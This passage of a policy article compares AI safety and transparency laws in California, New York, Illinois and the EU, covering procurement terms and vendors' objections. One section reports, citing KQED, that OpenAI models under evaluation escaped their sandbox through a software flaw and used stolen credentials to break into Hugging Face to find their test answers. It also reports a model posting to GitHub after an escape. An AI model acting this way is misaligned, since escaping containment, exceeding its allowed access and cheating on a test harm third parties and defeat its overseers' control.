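The company must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report covers basics such as the release date and intended uses, and summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. SB 53 doesn't require the company to name the snapshot it tested or to describe the test well enough for someone to repeat it. It also leaves each company to explain in its framework when a model counts as substantially modified, so a vendor that loosened a filter could decide that it didn't need to publish a new report.

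SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, and whether a large developer follows its framework. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, through one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon. A false claim about a bioweapon filter could therefore violate SB 53, but one about parental controls would not. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

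The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law without facing this fine.

Some information goes only to officials. Every three months, large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The public can't obtain either kind of report through a records request. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, with the companies' names removed.

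### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 gives no official a right to test a model or search a company's logs, so a company's own employees are best placed to compare its statements with its systems. The law bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. For example, if a covered employee found that the bioweapon filter skipped one group of users, although the company's framework says it checks everyone, she could tell the attorney general, and the company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to stop her.

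If an employee is fired and shows that her report probably contributed to the decision, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a skipped filter while fixing a billing system may not qualify. The list of people covered employees can tell also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. The protection may not extend to such conversations, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

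### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows SB 53 in its rules on misleading statements and on what companies must publish. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, has no whistleblower section, and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million.

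A new state office, DIGIT, can add reporting or publication requirements without waiting for the legislature, and this could be the difference that matters most to outsiders. For example, it could require developers to name the snapshot they tested. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to a Taiwanese news report, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026).

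Negotiators also dropped a provision in New York's original bill that would have let the attorney general read companies' safety protocols without redactions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law makes companies keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't give officials a specific right to see it.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework from January 2028 and to hire an independent auditor every year from the same date. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers had originally planned to start in 2027. They also clarified who could be an auditor and how to protect proprietary information, after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

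The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. She has to report whether the company substantially complied with the section of the law that contains the framework duty and the ban on misleading statements. A thorough auditor would therefore compare the company's public claims about its bioweapon filter with the filter's logs. But the law doesn't require her to test the deployed system, and it sets no level of confidence like the AI Assurance Levels, so a less thorough auditor could confirm only that the right documents exist.

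The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and state officials ordinarily receive the redacted copy too. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the law doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. Providers must publish a summary of the training data and give companies that build products on a model documentation of what it can and can't do. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for technical documentation, including test results. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

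A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model the chapter covers. They publish summaries only if necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so customers may never see the detailed reports that officials receive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

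On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the main powers. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), and order corrective measures (Article 93). The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

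Article 92 would let the AI Office rerun a vendor's tests on the model that customers use, which none of the three state laws explicitly allows officials to do. The Act also treats false statements differently from the state laws. It allows fines for giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks, though other EU laws cover misleading advertising.

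| Law | What the public gets | What goes only to officials | Who can compare it with the product | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Employees, who can report violations | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | No one has a specific right, but the state office can add requirements | $1 million, then $3 million |
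| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same as in California | An independent auditor, and employees who can report violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation, test results and incident reports | The AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for misleading the AI Office |

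The AI Office began using its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). More than 30 companies received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so it can probably examine few models in depth.

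Outsiders can also prompt an investigation. The Commission has opened a complaint channel for the public, another for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. A software company that finds errors in its model supplier's documentation can complain to the AI Office as well as to the supplier.

Buyers will have to wait longer for most of the EU AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, until December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is now August 2, 2028.

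### An incident that SB 53 didn't cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were in a sandbox whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

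OpenAI didn't have to report the incident under SB 53. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But SB 53 makes an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior".

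KQED reads that exception as covering OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even without the exception, a regulator would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, and exploiting a software flaw isn't clearly deception.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped. Even if SB 53 had covered the incident, OpenAI could have reported it confidentially, and its customers might have learned nothing. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had first learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

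In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The state's legislative session was almost over, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

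The proposal fits the Hugging Face break-in well but may be too narrow. The day before OpenAI disclosed that incident, it disclosed another in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. KQED doesn't mention any theft of confidential information in that case, so the proposed definition might not cover a similar escape. A broader rule could require a report whenever a model gets out of an environment meant to contain it.

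The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

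### What governments ask for as buyers

Buyers can demand evidence by contract without a new law, and a large buyer can set the same terms for all its vendors. In memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies that buy language models to obtain an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad answers. The office had earlier told agencies, in memo M-25-22, to plan for continued testing and monitoring in their AI contracts.

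The documents required under M-26-04 are useful to agencies, but the memo implements an executive order against ideological bias in AI. A vendor could supply everything the memo lists without showing how often its weapons filter fails. The order also tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

The EU has published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the full version, the vendor promises the buyer to meet many of the AI Act's requirements, including those on documentation, record-keeping and accuracy. A city that buys high-risk software today can use the clauses to get much of what the law won't require until December 2027. The clauses don't cover things like price and delivery, so buyers attach them to an ordinary contract.

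### One purchase, term by term

Suppose a hospital is about to pay $200,000 a year for Helper, which will answer staff questions using patient records. The vendor says that Helper blocks at least 97% of attempts to see records the user has no right to see. None of the three state laws is likely to cover that claim, because a leak of this kind wouldn't be a catastrophe. The hospital could ask for these terms:

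| Subject | Possible wording | What a small clinic could probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "Helper" means the snapshot, system prompt and filter settings listed in Schedule A. | The snapshot's name, if the vendor offers fixed snapshots |
| Changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing anything in Schedule A, or notice within 24 hours after an emergency change. | Emails about new versions and retired models |
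| Testing | The hospital may test Helper without warning and publish the results, despite anything in the vendor's standard terms. | Written permission to test, but perhaps not to publish |
| Evidence | The test results in Schedule B are for the product in Schedule A and are less than 90 days old. The vendor updates them at each renewal. | The latest system card and a dated answer to a few questions |
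| Remedy | If Helper fails two monthly tests in a row, the hospital may cancel and recover its unused fees. | A monthly subscription it can cancel |

The right-hand column is an estimate, since vendors rarely publish the terms they negotiate.

A hospital buying an AI system needs a contract clause that lets it test the system, because the vendor's standard terms may restrict benchmarking and repeated attempts to open forbidden records could get an account suspended. The hospital should be able to test from an ordinary account, since the vendor could give a special test account a stricter filter. The tests should use invented patients so that a failure doesn't expose real patients' records.

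The parties also have to define failure. If the hospital makes 400 attempts a month and Helper blocks exactly 97% on average, about 12 will succeed. The contract could count 20 or more as a failed test. A product that met the promise would fail about 2% of these monthly tests by chance, so it would have roughly a one-in-five chance of failing at least once in a year. The remedy therefore requires two failures in a row, using new requests each time. A product that met the promise would have less than a 1% chance of triggering the remedy in a year. If Helper really let through 8% of attempts, it would fail two consecutive tests about 98% of the time.

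A refund clause in the purchase contract can also let a buyer recover its money without waiting for a regulator to act. The FTC's settlement with Evolv let some schools cancel their contracts but didn't get their money back.

If Helper runs on another company's model, its vendor may not know about every change. The vendor could still promise to pass on any notice of a change within two working days, and to rerun the tests in Schedule B whenever the underlying model changes. The hospital should also ask which company supplies the model and whether the vendor has locked Helper to one version of it.

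A small clinic has less bargaining power, but it can ask specific questions before it buys, such as "Does the filter check every request, including those sent through the API?" It should have the answer attached to the order, because under many contracts earlier statements by salespeople don't count. If the answer is false, the clinic has a dated written promise to rely on. Several clinics could also buy together and share the cost of testing.

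### Vendors' objections

Vendors argue that disclosure exposes trade secrets. The three state laws already let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. But they make the redactions themselves, and only Illinois will have an outsider routinely read the redacted text. A large buyer could arrange similar access by reading the system prompt at the vendor's office and keeping only its hash in case of a later dispute.

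Security is a better reason to delay disclosure than to withhold it permanently. A detailed incident report could help attackers before the company fixes the fault, but it is usually less dangerous afterward. A yearly summary without company names protects vendors long after the fix and doesn't show a hospital whether its own supplier had an incident. Advance notice of a filter change could also help attackers or delay an urgent repair. The hospital's contract therefore allows notice after an emergency change, and the notice needn't describe the new rule in detail.

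Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws conflict. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that the three states use the same core template. The legal texts mostly support the second view, since the states use the same computing-power and revenue thresholds, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three ordinary deadlines. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed New York's alignment with California for this reason.

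Companies must still file separately under each law and pay fees in New York and Illinois, and the rules could diverge if DIGIT adds requirements. All three laws let a company meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if officials designate one. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

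Tougher rules can also protect established companies from competition. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warns that OpenAI's proposed amendments could create a "moat" by raising costs for newer developers. A year earlier, OpenAI had told California's governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often couldn't. The $500 million revenue threshold already spares most start-ups the heaviest duties in the state laws, and California could apply the same threshold to any new duties. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they help OpenAI.
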